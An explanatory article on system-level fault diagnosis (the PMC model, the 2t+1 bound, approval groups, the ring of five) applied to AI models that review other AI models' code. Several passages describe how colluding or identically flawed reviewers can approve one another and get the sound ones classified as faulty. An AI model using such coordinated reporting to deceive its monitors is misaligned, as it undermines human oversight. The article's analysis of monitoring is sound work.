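# Who checks the checker in self-monitoring AI: finding reliable components by comparing their test results

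## Why a test result depends on the tester

System-level diagnosis is the study of how a system can find its own faulty parts when only other parts of the same system can test them. Preparata, Metze and Chien founded the subject in 1966 with *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which they wrote with computer hardware in mind. A part that runs a test may itself be broken, so a single result can't be trusted on its own. Instead, one considers all the results together and works out which combinations of working and broken parts could have produced them. Engineers now face the same difficulty with AI models that check the work of other AI models.

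Code review, the checking of a proposed change to a program before it goes into use, is an everyday example of the difficulty. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) follows a typical change to the code of Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Claude writes about 90 percent of the tool's code. It writes the change and runs the tests, and then a second agent (another running copy of the model, without the writer's working history) reads the change. Further agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each reported bug. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), the team also scores the reviewer against past incidents and drops any alteration to its prompts, tools or model that fails to raise the score. A classifier decides whether a change needs two human approvals, one or none, and only some parts of the code always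 need a person.

Arrangements like this are common. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure is probably best treated as rough. OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on every change its staff propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) state in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

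Suppose the process has only three models: a writer, a reviewer and an auditor who checks the reviewer. The reviewer passes a change, and the auditor finds nothing wrong with the reviewer. The pass is evidence that the change is good only if the reviewer is competent. The evidence for the reviewer's competence is the auditor's report, which is reliable only if the auditor is competent, and there is no evidence about the auditor. A fourth model could check the auditor, but then nothing would check the fourth. However long the chain is, its last member is untested, and the conclusions about all the others depend on that member being competent.

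*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes "infinite monitoring chains" as inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the experts on trust. Some AI models already act as "judges of judges". *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this approach, which responds to the fact that most earlier work automated evaluation without examining the evaluator. The survey finds the approach promising but lists biases shared between models as an unsolved problem. A judge will miss a bias that it shares with the judge it is checking.

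The regress is easy to miss in two parts of the coding case. First, the voting agents see only the bugs that some hunter has reported. They can reject false alarms, which Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives as the purpose of the verification step, but they can't catch a bug that every hunter missed. Second, paddo has a different company's model review changes that Claude has already reviewed. In 45 of 51 such reviews, the other model found at least one bug that was confirmed. But Claude checked the other model's findings and discarded about a quarter of them, so the count of what Claude had missed depended partly on Claude's judgement.

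A chain of checkers can end in something people trust on independent grounds, such as a human expert or a set of past incidents with known causes. Preparata and colleagues instead described a scheme in which parts test one another and none is trusted in advance. Broken parts are identified from the pattern of results and an assumed limit on how many parts could be broken at once.

### The basic model

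A *unit* is a component that is diagnosed and then kept or replaced as a whole, such as a processor, a software module or an AI model, even if it has thousands of parts. A unit is *sound* if it works correctly and *faulty* otherwise. When unit A tests unit B, the *test result* is 0 if A reports that B is sound and 1 if A reports that B is faulty. The *syndrome* is the complete set of results from one round of testing.

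The basic model assumes a reliable *collector*, which gathers the syndrome and reasons about it. Thulasiraman and Su note in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* that most algorithms in this tradition are meant to run on a single, highly reliable supervisory machine. The model therefore still requires a trusted party, but gives it a smaller job. The collector only has to receive zeros and ones and draw inferences from them, and does not need to know how to test processors or read code.

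What a tester may report depends on its own state, as follows.

| Tester | Unit tested | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0 |
| Sound | Faulty | 1 |
| Faulty | Sound | 0 or 1 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0 or 1 |

In the top two rows, a sound tester never misses a fault and never raises a false alarm, which is a strong assumption. The bottom two rows place no restriction on what a faulty tester reports. It may report correctly on some units and wrongly on others, or correctly for an entire round, and the model attaches no probabilities to these outcomes. If a faulty tester were always wrong, a collector who knew this could reverse its reports and use them, but the model doesn't assume such consistency. Any conclusion reached under these rules therefore holds whether the faulty unit is dead, erratic or controlled by somebody who wants to mislead the collector.

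A single test result therefore carries little information. Before the test, A and B could each be sound or faulty, which gives four combinations. If A reports that B is sound, this rules out only a sound A with a faulty B. If A reports that B is faulty, this rules out only the combination in which both are sound. A result of 0 therefore means only that if A is sound, so is B, and a result of 1 means only that if A is sound, B is faulty. For example, when an AI reviewer passes a program, the reviewer and the writer may both be good, or the reviewer may be bad and the writer either good or bad.

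### Two units, then three

Suppose that A and B test each other and each reports the other faulty. They cannot both be sound, because if they were, each would have reported that the other was sound. If A is sound and B is faulty, the results fit, because A's report is correct and B's could be anything. The same is true if B is sound and A is faulty. If both are faulty, any results fit. The collector can therefore infer that at least one unit is faulty, but not which. Assuming that at most one is faulty rules out the case where both are, but the collector still can't determine which one is faulty, because both remaining cases fit the results.

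Other results from a pair are more useful. If A reports that B is sound while B reports that A is faulty, A must be faulty. If A were sound, its report would be true and B would be sound too, but then B's report that A is faulty would also be true, which is a contradiction. But a method of diagnosis must handle any result, and with two units the deadlock can occur whenever one of them is faulty.

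If we add a third unit, C, and every unit tests both of the others, there are six test results. We still assume that at most one unit is faulty, so there are four possible situations. The table gives the syndrome for each situation, where A→B is A's report on B and x is a result that may be 0 or 1.

| Faulty unit | A→B | A→C | B→A | B→C | C→A | C→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
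| A | x | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | x | x | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x | x |

Any two rows have a column where one has a fixed 0 and the other a fixed 1. No syndrome can match both rows, so the collector can identify the situation that produced any syndrome it receives.

Suppose A and B report each other sound and both report C faulty. Only one unit can be faulty, so if A were faulty, B would be sound and would have reported A faulty. B reported A sound, so A must be sound. A's other reports are therefore true: B is sound and C is faulty. The collector doesn't need C's reports, which could have been anything because C is faulty. If A, B and C were AI reviewers that behaved as the model requires, the collector could identify the faulty one without reading any code.

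The diagnosis depends heavily on the assumption that at most one unit is faulty. Six results of 0 or 1 can form 64 different syndromes, and only 13 of them appear in the table (one for the first row and four for each of the others). Any of the other 51 shows that more than one unit is faulty. But two faulty units can also produce a syndrome that is in the table. Suppose A and B are both faulty and C is sound. A and B may report each other sound and C faulty, while C correctly reports both of them faulty. That syndrome is in the bottom row of the table, with both of C's entries equal to 1. The collector would wrongly conclude that only C is faulty, and could not detect the mistake from the results.

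The method assumes that at most t of a system's n units are faulty. The system is *t-diagnosable* if, under that assumption, the collector can identify every faulty unit from any syndrome. Preparata and colleagues proved that this requires n to be at least 2t + 1. The smallest case is t = 1, where three units that all test one another are enough and two are not.

### From chips to AI judges

Concern about complexity motivated the 1966 report. Digital systems had grown enormously over the previous decade, but work on automatic diagnosis still concentrated on systems with a single fault. Preparata and colleagues expected the next generation of computers to consist of single-chip units, each with several hundred active components. Nobody would be able to take such a chip apart for repair, but it would have enough computing power to test other chips. Thulasiraman and Su, who date the published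 version to 1967, add another reason for having the parts do the testing, one that grew stronger with time. The traditional method of feeding in signals from outside and observing the responses became virtually impossible for very large machines.

Much the same has happened with AI. An *AI judge* is an AI model that grades or checks another model's output, and people use AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Wang reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Corrada-Emmanuel distinguishes this economic motive from a deeper one, which arises when supervisors cannot judge the work at all because the models are more capable than they are or the task is beyond their understanding. In both situations the *answer key*, the set of correct answers, is unavailable, even though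 it may exist. An AI model resembles the 1966 chip in the respects that matter to the theory: its users mostly cannot open it up to find the defect, and it can test others of its kind.

The top half of the fault table fits AI models less well. A chip can reasonably be treated as either working or broken, but an AI model can be right about one program and wrong about the next, so the group may have no model that always reports correctly.

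### What a diagnosis can settle

Three questions are easily confused but need different evidence: whether something is wrong, which unit is wrong, and whether the answer to the task is right.

Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if two AI judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, they cannot both be entirely right. One can know this without seeing the tasks or the answer key, as long as the tasks have correct answers. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since both can make the same mistake.

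Disagreement alone doesn't show which unit is wrong, as the two-unit deadlock showed. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm has the same limit, since it can establish that at least one judge falls short of a required standard, but not which one. In the three-unit case, the collector can identify the faulty unit only because it has a third set of reports and a cap on the number of faults. If a team's two AI reviewers disagree, the team has good reason to hold a change back, but not yet to replace either reviewer.

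Even a perfect diagnosis identifies only which units are faulty, not whether the task's answer is right. A faulty writer may produce a correct program, just as a faulty tester may report a correct result. Conversely, models can pass every test their checkers set and still deliver the wrong thing. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, observes that code can pass its unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program) and still break the feature it belongs to, because neither the agent nor the test captures the full task. Trębacz and colleagues see a serious risk that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is one of several layers of defence.

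## How comparing test results identifies reliable units

The collector takes a possible set of faulty units and checks whether those faults could have produced the syndrome it received. If not, it rules that set out. The three-unit example had only four situations to compare, so a small table was enough. Larger systems need a general rule for the comparison and a way to avoid checking every possible set of faults.

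### Which faults fit the results

For short, a unit *approves* another if it reports 0 and *accuses* it if it reports 1. Fujiwara and Kinoshita (1978), in *On the Computational Complexity of System Diagnosis*, call a set F of units a *consistent fault set* if it meets two conditions:

- Every unit outside F accuses each unit inside F that it tests.
- Every unit outside F approves each unit outside F that it tests.

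The units outside F have reported exactly what sound units would report if the faulty units were exactly those in F. The reports of units inside F don't matter, since faulty units may report anything.

A system of n units has 2ⁿ possible fault sets, including the empty set, so five units have 32. If F contains every unit, it passes the check whatever the results are, because neither condition can fail when there is no unit outside F. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (Zhu, 2017) gives this as the reason for assuming an upper limit on the number of faults. Without a limit, the collector could never show that any unit is sound, because it could not rule out that all of them are faulty.

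It could still show that some units are faulty. In the earlier two-unit case, where A approves B and B accuses A, both consistent fault sets, {A} and {A, B}, contain A, so A must be faulty. Fujiwara and Kinoshita showed that a fast algorithm can find every unit that must be faulty in a system of any size.

The collector assumes that at most t units are faulty, so it discards every consistent fault set with more than t members. If one set remains, its members are the faulty units. If several remain, a unit that belongs to all of them is faulty, a unit that belongs to none of them is sound, and any other unit could be either. If no set remains, either more than t units are faulty or a sound unit has given a wrong test result. Fujiwara and Kinoshita call a system t-diagnosable if at most one set can ever remain.

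### Units that approve each other

The collector can easily check every possible fault set for five units, but a hundred units have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. It can avoid most of this work by looking at which units passed which others in their tests.

Suppose A and B approve each other. If A is sound, its report is true, so B is sound too. If A is faulty, B must also be faulty, because a sound unit never approves a faulty one. A and B are therefore both sound or both faulty. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) applies the same argument link by link. If B and C also approve each other, then A, B and C are all sound or all faulty, even if A and C never test each other. An *approval group* is a set of units linked by these mutual approvals, so its members are either all sound or all faulty.

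The results so far don't show whether a group's members are all sound or all faulty. But at most t units can be faulty, so if a group has more than t members, they must all be sound.

If every unit tests every other, such a group always exists. At least n − t units are sound, and they all pass one another's tests, so they belong to a single group. Since n is at least 2t + 1, this group has at least t + 1 members. A faulty unit cannot join it, whatever it reports, because it would have to pass a member's test, and faulty units fail every test run by a sound unit. Faulty units may form separate groups, but with no more than t members.

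Alon and colleagues include a puzzle about a factory that makes machines that can test other machines. In a batch of 100, exactly 51 work properly. If every machine tests every other, the 51 working machines all approve one another, while the 49 broken ones can't form an approval group larger than 49. The collector can therefore identify every working machine, even though nearly half of the 9,900 reports come from broken ones.

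In many systems each unit tests only some of the others, so the large group may not include every sound unit. It is still a starting point, because its members' reports are all true. The collector can also rely on the reports of any unit that a member approves, and it ignores those of any unit that a member accuses, since that unit must be faulty. For example, if member A approves D, which doesn't test A in return, then D is sound. If D then accuses E and approves F, E is faulty and F is sound, even though no one in the original group tested either. The collector continues until the units known to be sound have no more reports on unclassified units. Finding even one sound unit can therefore be very useful, as Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019) point out in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*. A unit that only faulty units test may remain unclassified.

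Often one unit can test another but can't be tested by it. Jin and colleagues, who apply the model to corruption in public bodies, note that the FBI probably has authority to audit a city's police department but not the other way round. A one-way approval doesn't show that two units are of the same kind, because a faulty unit may approve a sound one. The collector can instead look for a loop, such as one where A approves B, B approves C, and C approves A. If any unit in the loop is faulty, the unit that approved it is also faulty, and so on around the loop. The units in a loop are therefore all sound or all faulty, as in an approval group.

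### Five units, two of them faulty

Suppose that units A to E all test one another and that t is 2. A, B and C are reliable, while D and E are faulty. Each group approves its own members and accuses the other group's. Each row of the table gives one unit's reports on the others.

| Tester | On A | On B | On C | On D | On E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
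| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

A, B and C all approve each other, as do D and E, so the approval groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}. If A, B and C were faulty, there would be at least three faults, but the limit is two, so they are sound. Their reports are therefore true, and all three units accuse D and E. The collector concludes that D and E are faulty and ignores their reports.

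Checking all 32 possible fault sets gives the same answer. If A is sound, then so are B and C, which it approves, and D and E are faulty. The same follows if B or C is sound. If D or E is sound, both are, and A, B and C are faulty. Otherwise, all five units are faulty. So the consistent fault sets are {D, E}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D, E}, and only {D, E} has two or fewer members.

Only the size of {A, B, C} favours it here, because each group's tests pass its own members and fail the other group's. If those three were the faulty ones, the collector could wrongly clear them, as in the three-unit case. This is also why t must be less than half of n, since the collector could not choose between groups of equal size.

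D and E produce eight of the 20 results, so they could report in 256 different ways, and the collector would reach the same conclusion in every case. If D passed every other unit, for instance, A, B and C would still report it as faulty, and it would remain outside their group.

With this many tests, the collector could also just count how many units report each unit as faulty. Only D and E can report a sound unit as faulty, so a sound unit gets at most two such reports. Each faulty unit gets at least three, from A, B and C. Any unit with three or more reports is therefore faulty.

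The conclusion is much less robust to mistakes by sound units. Suppose that A wrongly accuses B and all the other results stay the same. A can't be sound, since it accuses B but approves C, which approves B. B can't be sound because it approves A, and C can't be sound because it approves both. The only fault sets still consistent with the results are {A, B, C} and all five units. Both exceed the limit, so the collector can at least detect that an assumption has failed. But if it responded by raising t to 3, it would classify the three sound units as faulty and the two faulty units as sound. AI reviewers do make isolated mistakes, so a collector that applied these rules to them literally could reach a badly wrong diagnosis after one mistaken report.

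### The ring of five

Preparata and colleagues began their 1966 report with a system that produces five test results instead of 20. Its five units stand in a ring, and each one tests only the next: A tests B, B tests C, C tests D, D tests E, and E tests A. No two units test each other, so no approval group has more than one member. Counting accusations doesn't help much either, since each unit has only one tester.

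Suppose that only A is faulty. B approves C, C approves D, D approves E, and E accuses A. A may either approve or accuse B. In this order, the results are 0001x, where x is 0 or 1. If another unit were faulty instead, the same pattern would start at a different place in the ring.

If t is 1, the collector can always identify the faulty unit. D passed E, so if E were faulty, D would be faulty too, making two faults when t allows only one. E must therefore be sound, and A, which failed E's test, must be faulty. If x is 1, A and B have each failed one test, but B's failure is unreliable because it came from A's test.

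The results become ambiguous if t is 2. The table gives the syndrome for each pattern of up to two faults, leaving out patterns that are rotations of those listed.

| Faulty units | B→C | C→D | D→E | E→A | A→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x |
| A and B | x | 0 | 0 | 1 | x |
| A and C | 1 | x | 0 | 1 | x |

The row for A and B can match the row for A. If both units are faulty but B approves C, the results are 0001x, the same as when only A is faulty. The collector can't determine whether B is faulty as well, because only A tests B. The ring is therefore 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

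A is faulty in both cases, though, so the collector can still identify one faulty unit. Preparata and colleagues found that whenever one or two units in the ring of five are faulty, the collector can identify at least one of them. Usually it can look for two approvals followed by an accusation, as when C approves D, D approves E and E accuses A. If E were faulty, D would be faulty for approving E, and C for approving D. That would make three faulty units, but there are at most two, so E is sound and A is faulty. A few syndromes with two faults contain no such sequence, but in those cases only one pair of faulty units fits the results, so the collector can identify both.

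An engineer could then replace A and run the tests again. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, write that with two or more faults in the classic five-unit example, "there is no way to tell which unit is faulty". That is right if the aim is to classify every unit in one round, but too strong if finding one faulty unit is enough.

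The same principle explains both the ring and the approval groups. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, prove that a consistent fault set containing a unit must also contain every unit that approves it, directly or through a chain of approvals. So if a unit and all its direct and indirect approvers together number more than t, that unit is sound. Members of an approval group all approve one another at least indirectly, so a count above t clears the whole group. In a chain, it may clear only the units near the end.

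### When every result is 0

Suppose that all five results in the ring are 0. If any unit were faulty, the unit that approved it would be faulty too, and so would the unit that approved that one, and so on around the ring. As Preparata and colleagues note, an all-zero syndrome in a ring therefore means that either no unit is faulty or every unit is.

The same is true if every unit tests every other, or whenever following the tests can lead from any unit to any other. It isn't true of a simple chain. If an auditor approves a reviewer and the reviewer approves a writer, but nothing tests the auditor, it is also possible that only the auditor is faulty, or only the auditor and the reviewer.

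An all-zero syndrome doesn't favour the possibility that all the units are sound over the possibility that all are faulty. The collector can rule out the second only by assuming a limit on the number of faults. Any limit below n is enough, because it means that at least one unit is sound, and it doesn't matter which. The limit has to come from outside the test results, such as from a record of how often units of this type fail.

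The basic model allows five faulty units to all approve one another, because it doesn't assume that faulty units report at random. If they did, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and every unit tested every other, all 20 results would be 0 (approval) only about once in a million rounds. But five copies of one AI reviewer with the same blind spot might approve one another every time, and adding a sixth copy wouldn't help.

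### How much computation a diagnosis takes

For a small panel of AI reviewers, computing time hardly matters. Ten reviewers have 1,024 possible fault sets, which any computer can check almost instantly. Computing time matters much more for the machines that motivated the theory. Zhu notes that some supercomputers have hundreds of thousands of processors.

To find approval groups, the collector goes through the results once, links each pair of units that approve each other, and identifies the connected groups. The time this takes grows linearly with the number of tests. If every unit tests every other and at most t units are faulty, the only remaining step is to read the reports of one member of the largest group.

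Jin and colleagues have another linear-time method, in which the collector takes any pair of units where one accuses the other and sets both aside. At least one of the two is faulty, because a sound unit would not accuse another sound unit. The collector repeats this until no accusations remain among the units that are left, declares the largest connected group of those units sound, and uses their reports to recover any sound units it set aside. In the worked example, it might set aside A and D, then B and E, leaving only C. Each pair contained at least one faulty unit and there were at most two faulty units in total, so C must be sound, and its reports correctly classify the other four. If every unit tests every other, the collector doesn't need to know t either, as long as most of the units are sound. Each pair it sets aside contains at most one sound unit, so the sound units remain in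 the majority.

Diagnosis is harder with fewer tests, because the approval groups may all be small, even in a t-diagnosable system, and the collector then has to combine several chains of reasoning. *An O(n^2.5) Fault Identification Algorithm for Diagnosable Systems* (Dahbura and Masson, 1984) gives a method that works for every t-diagnosable system with at most t faults. The number of steps grows no faster than n^2.5. For 100 units, that is about 100,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, whereas a one-by-one search would have to cover nearly 6 × 10²⁹ possible sets of at most 49 faults.

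Das and colleagues explain that the collector works out, for each unit, which others must be faulty if that unit is sound. In the worked example, if A is sound, D and E must be faulty, and if D is sound, A, B and C must be faulty. Whenever one unit being sound means a second is faulty, the second being sound also means the first is faulty, so the collector can draw a line between any two units that can't both be sound. In this example, six lines join each of A, B and C to each of D and E. At least one unit on every line must be faulty, and the smallest set of units that touches every line is {D, E}.

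Mathematicians call such a set a *minimum vertex cover*. Dahbura and Masson showed that in t-diagnosable systems, these covers have a special relationship to *matchings*, which are sets of lines that share no endpoints. The new method uses existing fast algorithms for finding the largest matching to identify the faulty units. In the example, the lines A–D and B–E form a largest matching. They share no endpoints, so at least two units must be faulty.

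Other researchers have given up generality or simplicity for speed. Allan, Toida and Kameda (1975), in *A diagnosing algorithm for networks*, had earlier published a method whose running time is proportional to the number of tests multiplied by t, the number of faults the system can handle. *On the diagnosing algorithm for networks* (2000) gives an example that this method misdiagnoses, and a correction. Sullivan (1988), in *A O(t3+|E|) fault identification algorithm for diagnosable systems*, reduced the time to the order of t³ plus the number of tests, which is much faster when faults are rare. For 1,000 units with 10,000 tests and at most 10 faults, Sullivan's formula gives 11,000 steps, against about 32 million for Dahbura and Masson's.

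All these methods rely on knowing that the system can handle the assumed number of faults. Without that knowledge, the collector may find several consistent fault sets, and Fujiwara and Kinoshita suggest treating the smallest as the most likely. Finding the smallest set is *NP-hard* in general, which means that a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve the travelling salesman problem and many others quickly. Every known algorithm becomes extremely slow in the worst cases.

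Finding the smallest set of faulty units that explains the test results is hard in an arbitrary network. Suppose every two linked units report each other as faulty. At least one unit in each linked pair must then be faulty, and any set that includes at least one unit from each pair is consistent with the results. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Dahbura and Masson avoid this difficulty by restricting which networks they allow.

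Rings are an easy special case. Fujiwara and Kinoshita showed that the collector can find the smallest possible number of faults in linear time. It halves the length of each unbroken run of 1s around the ring, rounds each result up, and adds them. In the ring of five, 00011 has one run of two 1s, so one fault is enough to explain it, while 01111 has one run of four, so at least two faults are needed.

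A large majority of sound units also makes the problem easier. Alon and colleagues studied well-connected networks in which the number of tests per unit stays fixed as the network grows. If the sound units exceed half by a large enough margin, grouping the units classifies almost all of them in linear time. If they exceed half by only a small fraction, the reports still contain enough information to classify almost every unit, but deciding whether the reports are consistent with a majority of units being sound is NP-hard.

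## How many faulty units can be tolerated

A t-diagnosable system needs at least 2t + 1 units, so the faulty ones must be a minority. Preparata and colleagues also proved that 2t + 1 units are enough if every unit tests every other. Five units can then tolerate two faulty ones, and 101 units can tolerate 50.

### Why 2t units are too few

Suppose there are four units and up to two may be faulty. Each unit approves one partner and accuses the other two.

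| Tester | On A | On B | On C | On D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

If C and D are faulty, A and B are sound and must have reported correctly, while C and D could have reported anything. The same holds with the pairs swapped if A and B are faulty. Both explanations involve two faults, which is within the limit, so it is impossible to tell from these results which pair is faulty.

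The general proof by Preparata and colleagues works the same way. If n is 2t or less, the units can be split into two groups of at most t members each. If each group reports its own members as working and the other's as faulty, the syndrome is the same whichever group is faulty. This holds for any arrangement of tests, because leaving some out only removes evidence. Repeating the tests doesn't help, since the faulty group can give the same answers every time. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, because every possible test has the same result in both situations.

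In the factory puzzle described earlier, 51 working machines out of 100 were enough to determine whether each machine worked. With 50, as Alon and colleagues point out, the collector can't be sure that any particular machine works, because the broken machines can approve one another and accuse all the working ones. The same problem arises with fewer working machines. If only 40 work, 40 of the broken ones can imitate them by approving one another and accusing all the others, so the collector can't tell the two groups apart.

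### Why 2t + 1 units are enough

Now suppose n is at least 2t + 1 and every unit tests every other. The collector fails only if the results fit two different fault sets, F and G, each with at most t units. Together F and G contain at most 2t units, so at least one unit, W, is in neither. Since F and G differ, some unit, X, is in only one of them.

W tests X, and both explanations treat W as sound, so its report on X must be true under both. But X is faulty under one explanation and sound under the other, so W must report 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The two fault sets therefore can't both fit the test results. The true fault set always fits, so it is the only one that does, and the collector can identify it.

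Preparata and colleagues proved this half differently, by finding a loop of more than t units that approve one another. The argument with W shows why the extra unit is needed. To choose between two explanations, the collector needs a test in which a unit that is sound under both checks a unit that is faulty under only one. Researchers still rely on this criterion. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) states that two fault sets can be told apart if and only if such a test exists. With only 2t units, two fault sets of t can cover the whole system, which leaves no unit to act as W.

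The theorem applies to the basic model, in which a trusted collector gathers the test results and faulty testers can report anything. If the units must agree among themselves without a collector, the classic requirement is higher, at 3f + 1 units for f faulty ones. Models that restrict what faulty testers can report sometimes need fewer units.

### When most of the units are faulty

In the earlier example with five units, the sound units A, B and C formed one approval group and the faulty units D and E formed another. If A, B and C were instead the faulty units and reported one another as sound, all 20 results could be the same.

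A collector that assumes at most two faults therefore classifies D and E, the only sound units, as faulty and A, B and C as sound. D and E reported correctly on every unit they tested, but the collector ignores their reports because it has classified them as faulty. The results don't reveal the mistake, because D and E form the only fault set within the limit that agrees with every report from the units outside it. If an engineer replaces D and E with two new sound units, A, B and C can report those as faulty too, and the collector will make the same mistake.

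This deception requires one exact combination of results from A, B and C. D and E are sound, so they report each other as sound and the other three as faulty. Any fault set that leaves out D or E must therefore include A, B and C, which exceeds the limit of two. That leaves {D, E} as the only possible set, and it fits only if A, B and C report one another as sound in all six of their mutual tests and report D and E as faulty in their other six. These 12 results can combine in 4,096 ways, and only this one deceives the collector. The other 4,095 fit no set of two or fewer faults, so they show that the assumption of at most two faulty units is false.

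Three processors that broke down separately and reported at random would almost never produce the one bad pattern, but an attacker who controlled all three could produce it every time. Three AI reviewers might also produce it without intending to deceive, if they shared a mistaken standard that all three met and the two reliable reviewers didn't.

### Where the limit comes from

The method depends on a limit, t, on the number of faulty units, which *testing strategy in multiprocessor systems with cube connections* calls "an assumption or a priori knowledge on the fault bound". The smallest fault set consistent with the test results gives the minimum number of faulty units, which is two in the five-unit example, but the results never give a maximum below n, the total number of units. Finding a fault set of t or fewer units that fits the syndrome is therefore not evidence that t was high enough.

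One can, however, estimate how safe the assumption is from the failure rate of individual units. Suppose each unit is faulty with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of n units are faulty is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With five units and p = 0.1, this gives:

- three faulty units: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
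- four faulty units: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- five faulty units: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, so more than two units are faulty about 0.86 per cent of the time. The next table gives the probability that more than t units are faulty in other systems, with t as large as the theorem allows.

| Units (n) | Largest t | More than t faulty, p = 0.1 | More than t faulty, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
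| 3 | 1 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.86% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6% | 25.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.27% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.09% | 9.9% |

Adding one unit to an odd-sized system makes a working majority less likely, because the new unit could be faulty and the system can't tolerate any more faults than before. Four units, like three, can tolerate only one. Adding units in pairs reduces the risk of not having a working majority if p, the probability that a unit is faulty, is below 0.5, and it helps much more when p is small. Going from three units to nine cuts the risk by a factor of about 30 if p is 0.1, but only by about half if p is 0.3. If p is 0.5, the risk is one half for any odd-sized system, and above 0.5, extra pairs increase it.

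These probabilities apply before anyone has seen the test results, which can change them a lot. Suppose that faulty units always collude in the way described above, and that a panel of five splits three to two. Either the two are faulty, which has a prior probability of 7.29 per cent, or the three are, which has a prior probability of 0.81 per cent. The collector would therefore be wrong in 10 per cent of such splits, because the larger group is the faulty one, even though the assumption fails in fewer than 1 per cent of all rounds.

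The calculation also depends heavily on faults being independent. If five AI reviewers were identical copies that shared every fault, the chance of all five being faulty at p = 0.1 would be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 100,000.

### Finding only some of the faulty units

Diagnosis can have an easier goal than finding every faulty unit and no others. *(t, k)-Diagnosable System* (Araki and Shibata, 2003) defines two terms for classifying these goals. A diagnosis is *correct* if it never labels a sound unit faulty, and *complete* if it includes every faulty unit. A diagnosis that identifies exactly the faulty units is both correct and complete.

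In *sequential diagnosis*, the collector has to find at least one faulty unit in each round, not all of them. It could do this in the ring of five with two faults.

Sequential diagnosis also needs at least 2t + 1 units. With 2t or fewer, the two groups in the earlier proof have no members in common, so no unit is faulty under both explanations, and the collector can't safely replace any of them. Sequential diagnosis can use fewer tests, but it takes more rounds. If each round is sure to find only one faulty unit, finding six may take six rounds. Araki and Shibata define an intermediate goal, in which each round finds at least k faulty units, or all of them if there are no more than k. With k = 2, finding six takes at most three rounds. They show that this goal also needs 2t + 1 units.

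That number is a minimum, and it may not be enough if there are few tests. Araki and Shibata describe a ring of 13 units with up to six faults, which meets the minimum exactly. They construct a syndrome that fits three different sets of six faulty units, and no unit belongs to all three, so the collector can't identify even one faulty unit.

Repeated rounds also depend on the replacements working. An engineer can replace a broken processor with a new one of the same type, which may well be sound. But a new copy of a faulty AI model has the same fault, so the engineer would have to use a different model or correct the original.

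### Accepting some sound units among the suspects

The opposite compromise is to give up correctness. In *t/s-diagnosis*, which Friedman introduced in 1975, if at most t units are faulty, the collector names a set of at most s suspects that is sure to contain every faulty unit. Some of the suspects may be sound.

The ring of five shows how this works with t = 2. Suppose B accuses C, C approves D, D approves E, and E accuses A. As before, two approvals followed by an accusation mean that A is faulty. The other faulty unit is either B or C, and A's report about B cannot settle which. The collector can therefore list A, B and C as suspects and be certain that D and E are sound. Replacing all three suspects removes both faults in one round but discards one sound unit.

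This ring never has more than three suspects, so it is an example of t/(t+1)-diagnosis, the case that Das and colleagues study. They note that a system can use far fewer tests if some sound units are allowed among the suspects. But the system still needs at least 2t + 1 units, except in trivial cases where the suspects could be the entire system. With 2t or fewer units, the two groups from the earlier proof together contain every unit, so every unit is a suspect.

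Thulasiraman, Das and colleagues (1999) report in *Correct Diagnosis of Almost All Faulty Units in a Multiprocessor System* that if the collector can always keep the number of suspects to t or fewer, at most one unit is left in doubt, and an algorithm can identify that unit. They also cite a result by Kavianpour and Friedman that aiming for t or fewer suspects may double the number of faults a system can handle with the same amount of testing per unit.

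It has an awkward side effect, though. Thulasiraman and colleagues describe a system with one unit that tests others but is not tested itself. No test can clear that unit, so it remains a suspect even when the whole system is sound. They solve this by having each unit tested by at least one other, so that the collector can recognise a fault-free system. The collector may still miss one faulty unit in the first round, but it finds that unit in a second round if the replacements are good.

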